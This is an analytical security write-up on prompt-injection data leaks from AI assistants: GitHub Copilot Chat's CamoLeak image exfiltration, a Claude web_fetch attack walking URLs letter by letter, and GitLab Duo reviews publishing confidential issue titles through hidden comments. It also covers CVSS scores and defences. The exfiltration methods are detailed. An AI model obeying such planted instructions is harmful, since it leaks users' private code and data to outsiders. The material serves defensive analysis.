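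GitHub's *Showing tool calls and other improvements to Copilot Chat on the web* (February 2026) doesn't mention images in replies either. It lists changes as small as better suggestions in the repository search, so GitHub would probably have announced it if images had returned.

### Links and file previews

The fix doesn't cover links, which Mayraz had used in his early version of the theft. One link carries far more data than the images did, but the victim has to click it.

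According to GitHub's application card for Copilot Chat, replies on github.com may include links to source files, issues and documentation. The card's section on safety measures describes a filter for harmful content and a check for code copied from public projects, but no check on where links lead. GitHub may have one that it hasn't documented, but it would be risky for users to assume so.

Since the February 2026 update, the chat has shown each tool call as it happens, so a developer who asks about a public pull request could notice Copilot searching a private repository. This warning would often have come too late with CamoLeak's images, but with a link the developer still has time to stop, because no data leaves before the click.

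Copilot can also generate files, which users open in a panel beside the conversation. GitHub announced on 25 June 2025 that previews of HTML files could load outside images and JavaScript libraries (*Improved attachments and larger context in Copilot Chat in public preview*, 2025). Two weeks later, it made previews of HTML, Markdown and diagrams available to everyone on github.com (GitHub, 2025).

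A preview could in principle leak data in the same way as a reply. Planted text could ask Copilot to write a web page with private code in an image's address, and the browser might request the image when the user clicked "Preview". Whether this would work depends on how GitHub restricts the panel, which neither announcement explains. Legit Security doesn't mention testing previews, and its statement that GitHub disabled images "completely" is about Copilot Chat in general.

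### Whether Camo changed

Some reports also describe a change to Camo. SecurityWeek wrote that GitHub had solved the problem "by disallowing the use of Camo to leak sensitive user information". Petri's *GitHub Copilot Chat Hit by ‘CamoLeak’ Flaw Allowing Silent Data Exfiltration* reports that GitHub disabled images and blocked this use of Camo. Legit Security reports only the first of these measures.

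The accounts probably describe one change. Once the chat shows no images, nobody can use Camo to leak data through a reply, so SecurityWeek's sentence is true even if GitHub didn't change Camo. Petri may have mistaken a description of that result for a second measure. GitHub's guide and its 2026 announcements about the chat don't mention Camo.

According to GitHub's *camo*, GitHub can ban particular images from Camo. It may have banned Mayraz's, but another attacker could still have set up a new server and had GitHub sign a new set of addresses.

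### Ways to keep images

GitHub could instead have loaded images only when the user asked for them. OpenAI does something similar for ChatGPT. Its *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes a safeguard that checks outgoing requests for information from the conversation. If it finds any, it either shows the user what would be sent and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request.

Such a warning would reveal little in CamoLeak, because each address contains only a signature and the location of a ready-made image. The number of images is a better clue. If every image needed its own click, the victim would see 20 placeholders for a 20-character key and would have to click them all in the right order. A single button to load every image in the reply would be more convenient, but one click would send the entire key.

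Another option is to sign images again for each reader. With its secret key *K*, GitHub could sign the reader's account and the time along with the image's address:

HMAC(*K*, address ‖ account ‖ time)

The addresses Mayraz had prepared would then fail in the victim's chat. But GitHub itself would have to sign the images in the victim's reply, and it would need a rule for choosing which ones to sign. If it signed them all, it would also sign addresses containing private code, which would be worse than the original flaw.

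If GitHub signed only images that already appear on the page, an attacker could get around this by adding 64 transparent images to the pull request's description, one for each character. Readers wouldn't see them, and Copilot could repeat them in its reply to spell out the secret.

GitHub could make images safer by fetching each outside image once, when someone posts it, and letting the chat display only the stored copy. The attacker's server would then receive the same 64 requests whatever Copilot later wrote, so the attacker would learn nothing from them. GitHub would have to ignore the random numbers that Mayraz added to force new requests. Images that change often, such as badges showing whether a project's tests pass, would go out of date.

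Rehberger suggests a weaker form of this for ChatGPT in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. He proposes storing each response for a few minutes, or stopping the assistant from visiting the same address twice in a session. The first request for each address would still reach the attacker, so a reply could leak 64 bits by loading one of the 2⁶⁴ possible combinations of 64 addresses. That is about half of the 120 bits in a 20-character key, and the order of the requests could carry more.

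### Permitting only known addresses

GitHub could also permit only addresses that were in the conversation before Copilot replied, which would stop Copilot from adding private data to an address. But Mayraz's hidden comment had already put his Camo addresses in the conversation, so this rule would have blocked his images only because of the random numbers at the end of their addresses. He could have avoided those numbers by preparing several addresses for each character.

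Researchers have bypassed rules of this kind in two other assistants. Zvika Babo bypassed one in ChatGPT with a list of ready-made addresses, one for each character. Radware reports that he could email the victim the list, and that OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December 2025, 81 days after he reported it.

The second case involves `web_fetch`, a tool that Anthropic's Claude uses to read web pages. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, Claude could open addresses from the user and from search results, as well as any that appeared in pages the tool had already fetched.

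Willison (2025) noticed this when Anthropic released the tool. He had hoped that Claude could open only addresses from the user's own messages, and was disappointed that the rule also accepts addresses from fetched pages. This lets whoever writes a page add to the list of addresses Claude can open.

Ayush Paul showed how to exploit this in *The Memory Heist*, which *The Read-Only Lie*, by dyb, dates to 9 July 2026. Paul built a website for an imaginary coffee shop. When Claude visited, the site told it to identify its user by moving through a directory of profiles one letter at a time, claiming that this was how AI assistants logged in. According to Willison (2026), the site showed the instructions only to visitors whose browser identification contained "Claude-User", so a person who checked the page would have seen nothing odd.

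In a simplified version with invented addresses, a user called Ana would cause these requests:

1. Claude opens the site's directory, which links to `/a`, `/b` and so on.
2. Claude opens `/a`, and the new page links to `/aa`, `/ab` and so on.
3. Claude opens `/an`, and then `/ana`.

Claude never made up an address, but the last request contained the whole name. A ten-letter name takes ten pages. Each choice among 26 letters carries log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits, so the name carries about 47 bits. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer, which Claude remembered from earlier conversations.

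Paul's method has an advantage over CamoLeak because his server could create the next 26 links after each choice, whereas Mayraz had to list every address in advance. No address occurred twice, so Rehberger's suggestions would not have helped. Each address also contained all the letters so far, which preserved their order.

dyb points out that `web_fetch` can only ask for pages and can't submit anything to a website. That sounds harmless, but the request for a page already tells the server which page Claude chose. Developers who use the tool in their own products can cap the number of pages it fetches, and a cap of five would have cut Paul's names short. Anthropic's documentation sets no cap by default.

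Anthropic confirmed the flaw through HackerOne, according to dyb, but Willison reports that the company paid Paul no reward, saying it had already found the problem internally. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links inside pages it had fetched. Paul's attack had used such links, which Anthropic's documentation listed as permitted while warning of "residual risk".

The stricter rule suits a tool that mainly opens pages the user has asked about. It would be harder to apply to Copilot Chat, because a user who asks about a pull request wants the assistant to use what a stranger wrote there. If GitHub accepted image addresses from the pull request, an attacker could supply them, but accepting only addresses the user had typed would block nearly all images.

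OpenAI has tried to solve this with a list of addresses from the public web. *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that OpenAI collects them with a crawler, a program that has no access to anyone's chats. ChatGPT can load an image or page automatically if its exact address is in that list. Otherwise it looks for another source or shows the user a warning.

An address that contains a user's private data is unlikely to be in the collection, so this blocks the method Mayraz used on GitLab Duo. It doesn't fully block ready-made addresses. Rehberger notes that anyone with a large website probably already has 36 addresses in the collection, one for each letter and digit. On GitHub, an attacker could publish a README with 64 images and wait for a crawler to find the images' Camo addresses.

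OpenAI also argues against using warnings too freely, because people learn to click through warnings they see often. A button for loading images in Copilot Chat would have the same problem.

Given these weaknesses, it was reasonable for GitHub to remove images. If it brings them back, stored copies look like the best of these options, because attackers learn nothing from the requests even if they chose every address.

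### The severity score of 9.6

Legit Security gives CamoLeak a CVSS score of 9.6 out of 10, which counts as critical. It doesn't say who calculated the score or publish the vector (the list of ratings behind it). The score may come from Legit Security itself, GitHub or the HackerOne report.

The standard formula narrows down what the score assumes. In version 3.1 of CVSS, if a flaw in one component can harm another, the score is

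1.08 × (impact + exploitability),

rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10. For an attack that works over the internet and needs no special conditions,

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × *P* × *U*.

*P* is 0.85 if the attacker needs no account and 0.68 if they need an ordinary one. *U* is 0.85 if the victim does nothing and 0.62 if the victim must take part. The impact is about 5.76 if the attack does serious damage to both confidentiality (keeping data private) and integrity (keeping it correct).

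To carry out CamoLeak, an attacker needs a GitHub account to post the pull request, and the victim has to ask Copilot about it. Exploitability is then about 2.27, and the score is 1.08 × (5.76 + 2.27), or 8.7 after rounding up. Reaching 9.6 takes different assumptions:

| Attacker needs an account | Victim must take part | Serious damage to | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Confidentiality and integrity | 9.6 |
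| No | Yes | Confidentiality, integrity and availability | 9.6 |
| Yes | Yes | Confidentiality and integrity | 8.7 |
| Yes | Yes | Confidentiality only | 6.8 |

The 9.6 more likely comes from the first row, because Mayraz never showed that the attack could make GitHub unavailable. CVSS counts any necessary action by another person as user interaction, so asking Copilot a question qualifies, even if the victim is only using Copilot normally.

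The rating for integrity is also debatable. Mayraz could make Copilot recommend a malicious package, which might do serious damage if a developer installed it, but the attack changed no stored code. The scores in all four rows depend on the attack being easy to repeat. If the model often failed to follow the instructions or miscopied the addresses, the attack's complexity would be rated high, which would lower the 8.7 to 7.7.

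STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code* (2026) lists a disclosure flaw in Copilot Chat from June 2026 with a severity score of 6.5. Like CamoLeak's, its published vector assumes serious damage to confidentiality and some action by the victim, but it assumes no damage to integrity and no harm beyond the faulty component. Those last two assumptions lower the score, so CamoLeak's 9.6 doesn't show that it exposed more data.

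### A wrong CVE number and a claim of real attacks

Several later articles, including one by MintMCP, wrongly identify CamoLeak as CVE-2025-59145, which belongs to an unrelated incident. According to MITRE's *color-name@2.0.1 contains malware after npm account takeover* (2025), an attacker used phishing to take over an account on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages, on 8 September 2025. The attacker then published a version of the package `color-name` with malware that tried to redirect cryptocurrency payments.

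The record doesn't mention Copilot. GitHub reserved the number on 9 September, 26 days after it fixed CamoLeak, and rated the malware 8.8 rather than 9.6. The confusion may have arisen because GitHub issued the number. The mistake could mislead a security team, since the record's remedy is to install a newer version of `color-name`, which has no effect on Copilot Chat.

Legit Security gives no CVE number for CamoLeak. Companies often don't request one for a flaw in a website they run themselves, because customers have no software to update.

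In April 2026, VPNCentral's *Hackers exploited GitHub Copilot flaw to exfiltrate sensitive data from private repositories* repeated the wrong number. Its headline also made a more serious claim, that hackers had exploited the flaw, but the article describes no attack on a real victim. Its account of the theft comes from Mayraz's demonstration, in which Legit Security took data from a private project it had set up for the test. Petri's article also refers to "cybercriminals" when describing steps that Mayraz carried out.

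*GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025), an entry in the OECD's monitor of harm from AI, classifies CamoLeak as an incident. It calls the flaw "actively exploitable" and cites proof-of-concept attacks as evidence. The phrase means that an attacker could have used the flaw, but a quick reader could easily take it to mean that one did.

There is no public evidence that anyone used CamoLeak to steal data before the fix. A victim would probably not have noticed an attack. GitHub was in a better position to check, because a theft would have sent a long run of requests through Camo to the same outside server. None of these accounts says whether GitHub searched its records for such a run.

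## June 2025 to 2026: leaks through GitLab Duo's code reviews

In the attacks on Duo Chat and Copilot Chat, the victim's browser had to send the private text to the attacker. GitLab Duo also reviews merge requests and posts each review as a comment on the merge request. Anyone can read that comment if the project is public, so private information in a review reaches outsiders without an image or a link. On 1 June 2025, ten days after Legit Security published its attack on Duo Chat, a researcher known as rogerace reported a way for an outsider to cause such a leak.

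### Internal notes in a public review

rogerace had found a related leak two weeks earlier, and it didn't involve an attacker at all. Developers can request a review by mentioning Duo in a comment. As rogerace (2025) described in *Internal Note Leak From Gitlab Duo When Review Merge Request*, the review sometimes summarised internal notes, the comments that GitLab hides from people outside the project's team.

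In the test, rogerace wrote an internal note warning that a merge request was malicious, then asked Duo for a review. The public review summarised the note, and rogerace could read the review in a private browser window. The leak tended to happen when the note seemed important, or when the user asked Duo to summarise the comments.

rogerace wasn't sure whether to blame GitLab or a careless user, but pointed out that the user had only followed GitLab's documentation, which gave no warning. GitLab treated the leak as a flaw in its software. GCVE's *CVE-2025-4976* (2025) links to the report and dates the public entry to 24 July, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-4976* (2025) gives a severity score of 4.3.

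Duo had read the page with a team member's access and then written text that the public could read. A filter for planted instructions would not have helped, because there were none.

### A comment that only Duo could read in full

The second report, *Invisible Prompt Injection Can Manipulate GitlabDuo Review for Merge Request* (rogerace, 2025), showed that an outsider could choose what Duo revealed. Any comment posted above the review request could influence the review. For example, when a comment told Duo to begin every paragraph with a certain phrase, Duo did so.

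The attack went as follows:

1. A developer mentions a confidential issue in a public merge request, for instance by giving its address and asking others to see it "for compliance". Outsiders can see the address but can't open the issue.
2. The attacker, who needs only an ordinary account, posts a comment. It tells Duo to look up the title of any issue mentioned on the page and to include the title in its review, with the reason for the mention.
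3. A developer who has access to the issue asks Duo for a review.
4. Duo looks up the issue and posts a review containing its title.
5. The attacker reloads the page and reads the title.

A developer who saw the attacker's comment would probably delete it, so rogerace hid most of it in a wiki-style link. Such a link has a label and a target, separated by a vertical bar, and GitLab displays only the label. The label was a greeting to the GitLab team, and rogerace put the instructions after the bar. Duo still received the whole comment.

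rogerace had already reported this way of hiding text, but the report was closed as "informative". rogerace considered that fair, since at the time the trick could only make part of a comment invisible. joaxcar's hidden text had followed a similar course in 2024, when GitLab gave it a low score because it stole nothing by itself.

To check that the planted comment caused the leak, rogerace also requested reviews without it. In "numerous tests", Duo did not look up the issue and at most reminded the developers to check the address. rogerace doesn't report how often the attack succeeded with the comment. The test group had GitLab's Ultimate plan or a trial of it, with experimental and beta features turned on, so the demonstration doesn't show that every customer was exposed.

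Mayraz's attack on Duo Chat required the exact address of a private merge request. Here, a developer had already put the address on the page, and the attacker's comment could refer to any issues Duo found there. The same comment could therefore work on many merge requests, but rogerace tested it only with an issue that someone had mentioned.

### What the review revealed

The demonstration leaked the title of one confidential issue, but not the issue's description or discussion, or any private code. rogerace argued, without demonstrating it, that any sensitive reference could leak, and noted that merge requests often mention other confidential merge requests and snippets (short pieces of shared code). GitLab describes the flaw as a leak of "sensitive information from confidential issues", which could cover more than titles.

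A title can still be useful to an attacker. For example, if a confidential issue were titled "Password reset accepts expired links", an outsider would know which feature to attack and roughly how. Developers often write titles like this because the issue is confidential.

The method also delivers text more easily than CamoLeak did. A 50-character title would have taken 50 images through GitHub's proxy, whereas Duo could print it in one sentence. The attacker needed no server and had nothing to decode. But the developer who requested the review could see the title in the review and delete the comment. They might do so before the attacker looked, though GitLab normally emails new comments to people taking part in a discussion.

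### The score of 3.5 and the fix

Tenable's *CVE-2025-6945* (2025) links the flaw's catalogue entry to rogerace's second report. GitLab fixed the flaw on 12 November 2025, 164 days after that report, in versions 18.3.6, 18.4.4 and 18.5.2. GitLab treated this case as a security flaw and gave it a low severity score of 3.5.

The score follows from a few assumptions. When a flaw harms only the component that contains it, version 3.1 of CVSS adds two numbers and rounds the sum up to one decimal place. For this flaw they are

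impact = 6.42 × 0.22 ≈ 1.41

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.62 ≈ 2.07

The 0.22 represents a limited loss of confidentiality, with no change to stored data and no interruption of service. The exploitability formula is the same as in CamoLeak's score, except that the attacker's need for an account counts as 0.62 instead of 0.68. The other 0.62 represents the need for a developer to request the review. The sum is 3.48, which rounds up to 3.5.

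The most questionable assumption is that the loss of confidentiality is limited. rogerace proposed a low rating "for now". A high rating would change the confidentiality value from 0.22 to 0.56 and raise the score to 5.7, the same score NIST gave joaxcar's link attack, which could extract the description of a private issue. A low rating seems fair if only a title can leak. CamoLeak's score of 9.6 was based on the assumption of far greater damage.

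GitLab didn't explain in its release note what the fix changed. It could have blocked the demonstration by removing the hidden part of links before Duo read the comments, but an attacker could then have tried the same instruction in visible text. Preventing reviews from looking up confidential issues would have been a stronger fix because it would work whatever the comment said. The public descriptions fit either change. The release note lists versions from 17.9 onwards as affected, while OSV's *CVE-2025-6945* (2025) starts at 17.8.

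### Why rules about links and images don't apply

GitLab had already blocked Legit Security's image attack on GitLab.com, but rogerace's attack still worked there because the review showed the title as plain text. Sanitisers, allowlists and Content Security Policies (CSPs) could not block it, since the attacker only had to open GitLab's own page.

GitLab also hides the details of a confidential issue from readers who lack access, but only when a comment contains a reference to the issue that GitLab recognises. Once Duo has copied the issue's title into a sentence, the title is ordinary text, which GitLab would show to anyone who can read the review.

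GitLab could search each review for the titles of confidential issues before posting it. That would catch an exact copy, but an attacker could evade the search by planting a comment that tells Duo to translate the title or describe the problem in other words.

Alternatively, Duo could write only a reference and let GitLab fill in the details for each reader. GitLab already does something similar with code. According to Releasebot's *Gitlab Release Notes* (2026), version 19.5 can show lines from a repository inside a comment, but only to readers with access to that repository. This would work for quotations, but it wouldn't protect anything Duo wrote about the issue in its own words.

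### Two flaws with little public detail

GitLab has disclosed two other prompt injection flaws in related features. The first, from March 2025, affected GitLab Duo with Amazon Q, a version of Duo that includes Amazon's coding assistant. GitLab wrote that a specially crafted issue could manipulate the AI features and potentially expose sensitive project data to unauthorised users. AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, lists the flaw as CVE-2025-2867 and repeats GitLab's description. Neither explains what the crafted issue contained, which feature read it or where the data appeared. The data may have leaked through a published reply, but the description also fits a leak through an image or a tool.

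The second flaw, CVE-2026-15077, was in Duo's code reviews. GitLab fixed it on 29 July 2026 and wrote that untrusted content could let a signed-in user get information from projects they couldn't access. OSV's *CVE-2026-15077* (2026) adds the type of weakness but doesn't describe the attack. GitLab now publishes details of a flaw 90 days after the fix instead of 30, so the details of this one were due on 27 October.

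The published scores at least show what GitLab assumed about each flaw:

| | CVE-2025-2867 | CVE-2025-6945 | CVE-2026-15077 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | Duo with Amazon Q | Duo's code reviews | Duo's code reviews |
| Found by | GitLab employee | rogerace | GitLab employee |
| Fix released | 26 March 2025 | 12 November 2025 | 29 July 2026 |
| Severity score | 4.4 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Attack needs special conditions | Yes | No | No |
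| Another person must take part | Yes | Yes | No |
| Harm beyond the faulty component | Yes | No | No |
| Loss of confidentiality | Low | Low | Low |
| Risk of altered data | Low | None | None |
| Recorded type of weakness | Code injection | Command injection | Unsafe input to a language model |

The scores for the two review flaws differ only because the 2026 attack didn't need anyone else to take part. This may be because attackers could request the review themselves, or because the review started automatically.

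The 2026 flaw affected only versions 19.1 and 19.2. GitLab released a patch for version 19.0 on the same day but did not list that version as affected. A change in 19.1 therefore probably introduced the flaw. The flaw isn't evidence that the November 2025 fix had failed, but it shows that an assistant can become vulnerable again as its developers add to it.

The three entries also use three different categories for prompt injection, so a security team that searched the catalogue for one category would miss the other two flaws.

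### Other leaks up to the end of November 2026

Releasebot's collection of GitLab's patch notes from 21 October to 25 November 2026 lists no further leak through prompt injection in code reviews. It does include a leak of the same kind of information, but the notes don't mention AI in connection with it. When a public merge request referred to a confidential issue, GitLab prepared a version of the merge request's title for each reader, hiding private details where necessary. But it stored one copy and served it to everyone, so people without access to the confidential issue could read its title.

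That flaw, CVE-2026-105711, has the same 3.5 score as rogerace's, based on the same assumptions. In both cases, GitLab showed outsiders text that it had produced with an authorised person's access. In July, GitLab had fixed another flaw, caused by faulty permission checks, that exposed a confidential issue's title through a public merge request. Ordinary software can have such flaws too, so GitLab could not rule out these leaks just by making Duo resist planted instructions.

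A more serious flaw from June 2026 did involve AI. According to Mondoo's *CVE-2026-12053*, Duo Workflows, which carries out longer tasks, could reveal sensitive information already committed to a project. The severity score was 8.6, and the stated cause was insufficient output filtering. The description doesn't mention prompt injection or code review, so it would be wrong to count this as another case of rogerace's attack.

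### Limiting what Duo reads to what its audience may see

GitLab could prevent leaks through reviews by checking who will be able to read a reply before Duo gathers material for it. Let *A* be the set of people who can read the reply, and *R*(*x*) the set of people who may read an item *x*, such as an issue or a file. Duo may use *x* only if

*A* ⊆ *R*(*x*),

meaning that everyone who can read the reply may also read the item. The result depends on where the reply appears. Take a confidential issue that the developer asking the question can open:

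| Where Duo replies | Who can read the reply | May Duo use the issue? |
|---|---|---|
| Private chat | The developer | Yes |
| Internal note | The project's team | Only if the whole team may read the issue |
| Comment on a public merge request | Everyone | No |
| Slack channel | Everyone in the channel | Only if all of them may read the issue |

The last row has become relevant because GitLab began a limited release of Duo in the messaging service Slack in November 2026. Duo can now post answers about a project in a Slack channel where some members may not have access to that project.

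This rule would have blocked both leaks that rogerace reported. Duo would not have had the internal note or the issue's title when it wrote the public review, so it couldn't have revealed them, whatever its instructions. David C's rule, which lowers an assistant's privileges when it reads a stranger's text, would have stopped the attack but could have missed the accidental leak of a team member's note.

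The rule doesn't replace the checks on links and images. In Mayraz's attack on Duo Chat, only the victim could read the reply, so the rule would have let Duo use the private code, and the image would still have sent that code to an outside server. To block the attack with this rule, GitLab would have to count the server's owner as part of the audience.

The main drawback is that reviews would be less informed, because Duo couldn't check a public code change against requirements in a confidential issue, even if a developer wanted it to. This may matter less for security fixes, since teams often prepare them in private. For these fixes, GitLab's own staff must use a separate "security mirror" of the code, where outsiders wouldn't see the review.

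Duo could also post a full review as an internal note and a second one, based only on public material, for everyone else. This would double some of the work, and the outside contributor would miss any advice that depended on private information. GitLab would also have to handle changes in who can see a review. For example, if a company made a private project public, anyone could read the reviews written for its team.

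### Tracking private data through an assistant

A more flexible approach lets the assistant read private material but tracks where the information goes. Debenedetti, Shumailov, Fan and colleagues (2025) built one such system, CaMeL, and described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*.

CaMeL divides the work between two language models. One receives the user's request but none of the untrusted text, and writes a short program for the task. The other extracts information from untrusted text but can't use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program and labels each value with its source and who may read it. It checks these labels against a set of rules before the program sends or changes anything.

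Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a collection of tasks such as handling email, making bank payments and booking travel. In the revised version of the paper, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for a system without the defence. The loss is modest, but AgentDojo doesn't include code reviews on a site like GitLab.

Against rogerace's attack, such a system would write its program from the developer's request alone, so the planted comment could not add a step to look up the issue. If the program looked up linked issues anyway, the issue's title would carry a label restricting it to the team, and the system's rules could stop Duo from posting it publicly.

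Reviews are awkward for this approach because they combine many sources. Text based on items *x*₁ to *x*ₙ is safe only for people who may read all of them:

*R*(*x*₁) ∩ *R*(*x*₂) ∩ … ∩ *R*(*x*ₙ)

If Duo read 20 public files and one confidential issue before writing a review, the system would have to restrict the whole review to people who may read the issue, even if the review never mentioned it. Duo could avoid this by writing separate parts of the review from separate sources, but it might then miss problems that only show up when it considers the sources together.

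CaMeL also can't stop planted text from persuading Duo that faulty code is correct, since that requires no private data or extra tools. This has become more important as GitLab has given Duo's reviews more influence. Since October 2026, Duo hasn't repeated a finding in later reviews if someone has replied to it explaining why the code is correct. A beta feature released in November lets Duo approve merge requests, although GitLab doesn't count its approval towards the number of approvals a project requires.
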